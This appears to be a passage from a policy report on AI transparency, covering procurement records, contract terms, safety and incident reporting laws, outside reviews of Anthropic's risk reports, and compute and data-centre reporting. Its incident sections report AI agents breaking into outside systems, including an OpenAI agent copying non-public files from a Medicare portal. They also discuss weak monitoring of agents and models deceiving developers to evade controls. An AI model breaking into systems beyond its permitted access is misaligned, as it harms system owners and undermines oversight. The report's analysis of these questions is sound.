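For the larger deals, the main question is whether each buyer had a good reason to skip competition, such as only one company being able to do the job. Where the Procurement Act 2023 applies, the buyer should have explained its reason in a transparency notice before the award, and a reader could check these explanations. One of the deals was a £12 million contract between the Ministry of Defence and Adarga, a start-up, for a military AI platform.

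The £500 million is probably an underestimate. Sell to State searched for terms such as "AI", "LLM" and "ChatGPT", so it missed two Palantir contracts also awarded without competition, one with the Ministry of Defence for £240 million and one with the National Energy System Operator for £20 million. These two alone would raise the total by about half. The data also exclude purchases under long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers.

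The search overcounted in other cases. The largest contract it found is a Cabinet Office deal with KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI.

### Models inside other companies' contracts

In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that US defence and intelligence agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software. When an agency buys Claude this way, it pays Palantir, so the contract record names Palantir. American contractors must report many of their subcontracts, but the rule exempts general supply agreements that serve several contracts, and a language model licence could fall under that exemption.

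Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. None of them is a leading developer of language models, so the list shows little about whose models the government relies on.

In early 2026, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An agency could look up its own contracts with Anthropic, but it would have had to ask its other suppliers whether their products contained Claude.

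### One-dollar licences and flexible agreements

Some purchases cost so little that they barely show up in spending data. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude. A $1 order is far below the $25,000 threshold for advertising a US government contract, and below the threshold for reporting one. But it can introduce a system to an entire department, which may then find it hard to switch when the price goes up.

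According to Jamison, GSA estimates that its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion and that the programme has given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. Nobody can use the contract records to check the savings estimate, because it depends on how much agencies would have bought at full price. The discounts saved little if most agencies would have bought nothing at that price.

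The Pentagon's "other transaction agreements" are flexible and can be very large, and GAO found that agencies reported them inconsistently. If some are missing from the databases, the Brookings defence total is too low. But ceilings that officials never reach make it too high as a guide to future spending. The published records don't show which error is larger.

### Terms of use

Even a complete spending record doesn't show what the buyer may do with the AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over this. Denford and colleagues recount that Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Burr & Forman, the Pentagon had reportedly demanded permission for "all lawful purposes". The defense secretary then labelled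 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It published passages it had selected, and within days it announced extra wording on domestic surveillance after critics argued that the original left too much room for it. This is the clearest AI case of outside readers getting contract terms changed, but they couldn't check whether unpublished parts of the contract weakened the published passages.

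The public learned about the Anthropic terms only because of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's demand, the records would have shown only a supplier, two dollar figures and perhaps a change to the end date.

GSA handled a similar question in public when it published a draft clause for AI contracts in March 2026. The draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". After companies objected, the June draft limited use to the purposes of each contract (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Outsiders could read and comment on both versions because GSA was writing standard terms for many contracts. Terms that the Pentagon negotiates with one company are not opened to public comment in this way.

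### What vendors must tell the buyer

Two sets of federal rules now require AI vendors to give information to the agencies that buy from them. One is the OMB memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the new requirements to their purchasing policies.

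When an agency buys a large language model (LLM), it must ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask how the developer trained and tested the model. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

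The memo partly addresses hidden models by requiring agencies to also ask about language models built into other software. But OMB acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, that a vendor further from the original developer will generally have less information. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The other set of rules is GSA's final AI clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor uses AI only in its own office (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

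The table draws on Will's article and three other accounts of the final text: Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

| What the contractor gives the government | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change that materially worsens bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Within 7 days of identifying it | The change may already be in use |
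| Notice of a material breach of the clause | Within 72 hours | The contractor has to recognise the breach |
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | At least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | The contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" |
| A summary of an AI agent's recorded actions and sources | Through a documented interface | Covers only what the system records |
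| Documents and test methods related to bias | On request | An official has to ask |
| Written confirmation that it has deleted government data | At the end of the contract | Useful only if it covers copies and fine-tuned models |

The government can also run its own tests on the system its staff use and suspend it at any time. All this reporting is confidential, so Congress, journalists and rival firms won't know whether a contractor sent a notice or whether the agency acted on it.

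The duties are weaker when the contractor doesn't control the model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement. Zava gives the example of a Claude model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 30 November. A contractor that received the notice that day could wait until 7 October to tell the agency, which would then have 54 days to test a replacement.

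GSA's June draft clause would have required contractors to name, within 120 days of starting work, all the language models they used and the companies in specified roles such as developer and operator. The final version removed the definitions of those roles, so that requirement can't have survived unchanged. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, so a developer whose model runs on the contractor's own servers may have none.

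The clause covers contracts that GSA awards or manages. It does not cover the Pentagon's own agreements with AI developers, and it probably does not cover most of the potential value in the Brookings data.

### Thirteen purchases that auditors examined

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows what auditors can learn from the files underlying public contract records. GAO staff examined 13 AI purchases in depth at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. FedScoop reports that they also analysed 44 AI contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, along with supporting documents.

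Some agencies decided what they needed and awarded new contracts for it. In other cases, companies introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart from the award record, but the difference matters for oversight because an agency that starts with a vendor's product may never compare it with the alternatives. Agencies used both ordinary contracts and other agreements, and they often bought AI as a service rather than owning the software, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

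GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases and share them. OMB had already told agencies in 2025 to put such knowledge in a shared online repository. GAO picked these agencies partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies may well be no better at this.

The review covered how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they face and how ready they are to share what they learn. It did not aim to judge whether the 13 purchases were good value. An agency that keeps no systematic record of what went wrong will also find it hard to judge the value of its purchases, even with full access to its own contracts.

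## Safety and incident reports from AI developers

GSA's clause requires contractors to report problems to the agency that bought the system. California, New York and the European Union have placed duties on the companies that train the largest models, whoever their customers are. Some of the resulting documents are public, and others go only to officials.

### What developers publish and what they report

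California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, but most of its requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which safeguards they apply and how they decide whether to release a model. With every new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

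Under the statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They submit these summaries, and reports of "critical safety incidents", through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary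 with the names removed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles the California law but has a shorter deadline. The EU's rules come from its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
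| Public documents | Framework; transparency report for each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed |
| Confidential reports | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents | Full framework and model report; incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
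| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in revenue up to €300 million.

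*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that nearly all such rules require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess risks and reduce them. Drafts of SB 53 and RAISE would also have required developers to use outside evaluators, but the final laws only require them to disclose whether they used any. Illinois legislators kept the requirement in S.B. 315, which they approved in 2026.

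### Government access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a government review of such models before release. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, made the review voluntary, and companies may offer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let a federal standards centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

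Senator Mark Warner proposed a compulsory version on 21 July. His Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the bill's terms. Developers would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, and a new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the tests. Developers would also have to enter each model in a public NIST registry before releasing it.

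The NSA could not block a release or order a fix. It would send the developer guidance for "voluntary vendor actions", and a developer that cooperated with the tests but ignored the results would owe nothing. A developer that refused access would, after a seven-day warning, be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the guidance, or at least $36.5 million over a year. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days.

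The public would learn from the registry that a model exists, and the NSA would learn what the model can do. Officials would still need a separate legal power to stop a dangerous model. The government used one such power on 12 June, when it issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a related model, Fable. King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

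### The first year under SB 53

Outsiders can check the published frameworks, but they can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the first summary isn't due until 2027.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It added that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

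The Midas Project identified the discrepancy without inside information by comparing two OpenAI documents. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, so a discrepancy like this could lead to a legal case. But because OpenAI wrote the framework, it could argue about what it meant.

State enforcement also faces federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

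### What an expert reader found

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report and kept a fuller version internal. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version and published their assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

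Their best guess was that Anthropic was correct that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They could not confirm that the models were aligned. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

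The public version gave the same verdict as the internal report but a more reassuring account of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the METR researchers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not discover anything the company had left out of both versions.

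A second review, in November, had much wider access and examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that improves itself quickly could advance faster than safety work. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was literally true, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2.

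METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could not share most of its reasons for this conclusion. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Redaction mattered less in METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. The companies removed nothing important to the conclusions of the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), except where the report noted it.

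These reviews came months after the models were in use, too late to affect the decision to release them. But outside review led to smaller corrections. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought the report's evidence was too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low, although it accepted that conclusion based on other evidence. It expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

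Sometimes the request for records was enough to uncover an incident. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The scan had missed some transcripts that staff later gathered for METR, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

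*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and can't veto the risk analysis they publish, according to Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site. That answers part of the complaint about independence. But unlike a bank's supervisors, who can restrict the bank, METR still can't fine Anthropic or delay a model, and no law requires Anthropic to keep inviting it.

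### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and copied public and non-public files. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament at a senator's request.

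| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and cybersecurity coordinator know | 92 |

OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs and called the problem a "security vulnerability". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to come forward (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected.

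On the known facts, probably none of the reporting duties applied. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

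Nobody is known to have been hurt, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. The deception category requires evidence that the agent tricked OpenAI itself, and the published account contains none. RAISE was not yet in force. The EU duty probably didn't apply either, because it defines "serious incidents" as harms such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

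Australia's data breach scheme didn't fit this case either. It requires organisations that hold personal information to tell the people affected and the privacy regulator about a breach likely to cause serious harm. Here, Services Australia held the information, and the agent apparently took none of it. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how Australian criminal and privacy law might treat break-ins by AI, but making unauthorised access a crime doesn't oblige the AI's developer to report it.

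Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California, which has no duty to pass the report on to Australia. Counting from 12 August, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. RAISE's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. Meeting the RAISE deadline would have cut only 26 days from the 83-day delay, because most of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the incident.

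If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a developer that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline. OpenAI took about a week to notice that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Anthropic found its own January break-in seven months later. To close this gap, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and notify victims, as well as report incidents.

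### Enforceable promises, chosen by the company

The best argument for published frameworks is that they turn voluntary safety promises into legal ones. Before 2026, a company could abandon a safety policy and face only criticism. Now a large developer that breaks its published framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a penalty under California's SB 53. Publication also lets rivals, employees and campaigners notice breaches that the Attorney General's staff would otherwise have to find themselves, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

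Published reports can also include admissions that no rule required. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who is often harsh about Anthropic, discusses several in his review of Anthropic's August risk report. For example, the company disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and without restrictions, which outsiders would probably not have discovered.

However, each developer chooses what to promise. A developer that commits to ten safety tests and runs nine has broken the law, while a competitor that commits to three and runs all three has complied, despite running a third as many tests. This gives each developer's lawyers a reason to cut its promises to a minimum.

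Anthropic has both an older Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the arrangement was necessary for flexibility and that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Flexibility is a fair concern when models change every few months, but the Attorney General can't penalise a company for breaking commitments it hasn't made.

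Companies also choose which results to publish. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report their models' scores on tests of ability but not on most safety tests, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This makes it hard to compare developers on safety. Los Angeles restaurants could not withhold results from their hygiene grades in this way, because county inspectors chose the measure and did the scoring.

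The EU leaves companies somewhat less choice. Its code lists risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation of the public, which the American laws omit. Officials also receive the full model report, including what the published summary leaves out. But the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, and it does not yet have a record that shows how closely its staff read those reports.

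## Reporting of computing power and data centres

The safety duties in California, New York and the EU apply mainly to companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute. Each company determines for itself whether it has passed that threshold, and outsiders can seldom check.

### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would rather know what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers do know months in advance roughly how many chips they will use to train it and for how long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds because compute is easy to quantify, essential for training a leading model, and known early enough for officials to intervene. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out training runs above such a threshold, and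 only once or twice a year, so the rule would not burden other developers.

The basic estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is usually well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails.

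Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 3.08 × 10^26 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, so the model would be above it at 35% utilisation (1.08 × 10^26) and below it at 32% (0.98 × 10^26). The developer supplies the utilisation figure, and an honest engineer might defend either one, because utilisation varies during a run. A developer that expected 35% could also avoid the rules by stopping training a week early, much as Czech buyers priced contracts just under a threshold.

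A second method avoids utilisation. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the figure Meta published. But the method requires knowing the sizes of the model and its training data, which many developers keep secret.

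The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The 40,000 chips would pass that threshold in a little over eight days at 35% utilisation, so small disagreements about utilisation wouldn't change whether a three-month run crossed it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, a tolerance wide enough to cover both of the estimates above.

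### The American reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on computing power. Developers of powerful general-purpose models had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

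Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to support national defence. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report quarterly, with each report covering the past quarter and any activity planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had reported no changes seven times.

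The proposed reporting thresholds were 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips to reach its threshold. The cluster in the example has only 40,000, so the developer would not have to report it. If utilisation was 32%, the developer would not have to report the model either.

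In October 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. Much less is known about what officials did with the reports, which were confidential. The September notice lists intended uses, such as deciding whether to encourage certain kinds of model, judging which models were secure enough for military suppliers, and preparing for misuse by hostile states. These uses would suit an industrial planner better than a safety regulator. If the reports changed any decision, officials haven't said so publicly.

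President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The Defense Production Act still allows a president to ask for the same information, so a later administration could bring the reports back without new legislation.

No federal equivalent has replaced them. The voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 take place shortly before a model's release, whereas the Commerce rule would have required developers to tell officials about training runs planned for the following six months. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act sets no computing-power threshold. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but don't require those developers to publish how much computing power they used.

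### What developers disclose and what outsiders guess

Without a rule, most leading companies say little about compute. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had made the criteria harder in between, so the drop overstates the change in behaviour. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. OpenAI left the training compute and hardware out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

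Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates the missing figures. If the number of chips and the length of the run are public, it uses the first formula. If the size of the model and its data are known, it uses the second. Otherwise it infers the figures from test scores, prices or a company's chip purchases. It also uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest data centres.

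The estimate for GPT-4 is a fairly good one. According to a leak that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in 2023, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips (3.12 × 10^14 operations per second each) for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. The formula gives between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That range reflects only the leak's uncertainty about training time and utilisation. If the leak was wrong about the number of chips, the true figure could be well outside this range.

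Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. "Confident" estimates should be correct to within a factor of about 3 in either direction, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Even a confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 therefore covers a range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. A journalist could say with some assurance that such a model exceeds the EU's threshold, but not whether it exceeds California's.

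These estimates are good enough to show trends across the industry. They are poor evidence against a company that says it is just under a threshold, and those are the claims that need checking. An official with access to the company's cloud bills or records of chip use could quickly find out whether the claim is true.

### Europe's data-centre reports

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and other indicators every year, whether or not they run AI.

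The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' study of the first round of reporting, counted reports from 770 sites, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The data covered 73% of the estimated sites in Germany and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data.

The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because the regulators didn't know how many data centres had to report. The estimated total of 2,199 sites includes an unknown number that were too small to be covered, and the 770 that reported include about 100 with less than 500 kilowatts. The consultants could confirm that 608 of the reporting sites met the 500-kilowatt threshold. The compliance rate would be 55% if half of the 2,199 sites were covered, and about 28% if nearly all of them were.

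The consultants judged the data from about 77% of the reporting sites to be reliable. These were about 590 sites, or 27% of the estimated total. They tested whether the figures fell within a plausible range, so a plausible but wrong figure would pass. Some sites had apparently confused their units, and others reported almost no equipment per square metre. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped write the study, concluded that no clear picture of energy use had emerged, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

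Some of the gaps arose because it was the first year of reporting, several governments were late, and operators had trouble uploading files. A more lasting difficulty is that over half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to clients who own the servers. The operator may not know what the servers are doing, or may have signed a contract not to disclose it.

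### Who may see the European figures

The public gets only totals and averages, mostly by country. A clause in the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep data on individual sites confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, which sent the Commission identical proposals during the consultation. The final text followed them almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan, and the first draft did provide for publication "in aggregated form". The final clause went further than that draft by also ruling out freedom of information requests.

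Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could break EU transparency rules, including duties under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). Journalists who had requested the full data in all 27 member states then filed a complaint with the convention's compliance committee, as they explain in *Data Centre Silence* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026).

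According to people close to the Commission who spoke to Schmidt and Joyner, its internal reasoning is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. This is the usual argument for confidential reporting, and it could be right. But most sites didn't report even with confidentiality guaranteed, and confidentiality doesn't help operators who lack the data. Publication might even raise compliance, because data centres are hard to hide from their neighbours, who could notice if a local one was missing from a public list.

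The Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) in September, which gave Parliament and the Council two months to examine it. Under the July draft, as described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each site would get a public label by August 2027 with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The labels resemble Los Angeles restaurant grades, but the EU's database will calculate the grades from data that operators enter themselves. The Commission will consider partial auditing when it reviews the scheme in 2028.

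The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A 500-megawatt site with a ratio of 1.15 would get an A, while a one-megawatt site with a ratio of 1.95 would get a G. The label is meant to help people compare how well sites are run, but a town can't use it to find out how much electricity a new data centre will use.

### A disclosure bill in the US Senate

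Senator Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) in July 2026. It would cover data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. That threshold is high by European standards. Only 55 of the 698 European sites whose size the consultants knew had more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment.

The bill would require operators to report their monthly electricity and water use, along with their peak demand, backup generators, emissions and long-term power contracts. Operators would have to submit estimates for a new site at least 180 days before it opened. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports for each site every year, and the bill would override any conflicting confidentiality agreement.

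| | EU scheme | S.5054, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment or more | 25 megawatts of total demand or more |
| What the public sees | Totals and averages; site labels planned from 2027 | Each site's report |
| Check on the figures | Plausibility tests; auditing possible later | Officials may ask utilities for the same data |
| Information on computing | A measure of server capacity that may miss AI chips | None |

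The power to question utilities may be the most useful part of the bill. An electricity company charges for what it delivers and has no reason to misstate the amount, so officials could compare its records with the data centre's report. However, the bill sets no penalty for a utility that ignores a request.

An operator that negligently failed to file would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day, or $18.25 million a year. The maximum would double for an operator that knowingly failed to file or knowingly submitted false or misleading figures. King & Spalding read both tiers as covering misleading reports, but the bill mentions them only in the second tier. An operator that carelessly filed wrong figures on time might therefore owe nothing, and Europe's first round of reporting suggests that such errors will be common.

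The bill also doesn't name a federal agency to assess or collect the penalties. States could choose to receive the reports and impose fines, so a data centre in one state might face an active regulator while one in a neighbouring state had no designated regulator. Federal data centres are exempt from the operators' reports, and the White House budget office could exempt, on security grounds, information about sites that serve both government and private customers. King & Spalding think the bill is no more likely to pass in this Congress than the Secure AI Act.

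### What an electricity bill shows about training

S.5054 mainly addresses data centres' water use, power use and effects on neighbours, and it would do so better than the European scheme does. Such figures are only weak evidence of who is training large models.

An H100 chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 40,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 60 megawatts, and the 90-day run would use about 130 gigawatt-hours. A 60-megawatt site running constantly would use about 526 gigawatt-hours a year. That annual total would be the same whether the chips spent those 90 days training a model, answering users' questions, or running another company's weather forecasts.

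The number of operations per unit of electricity also varies. Nvidia's next generation of chips performed nearly twice as many, so the same amount of electricity could represent nearly twice as much training. A developer can split a training run across several sites that are reported separately. The reports would also be old, because an operator would have until the end of 2028 to report its electricity use for January 2027. A model trained that month might already have been withdrawn by then.

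Low electricity use is more informative than high use. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation, H100 chips would need about 42 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a site that used 5 gigawatt-hours in a year almost certainly didn't train a model with that much computation on its own. If a site used more, someone would have to ask what its chips were doing, and neither scheme requires an answer.

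### Computation that the thresholds miss

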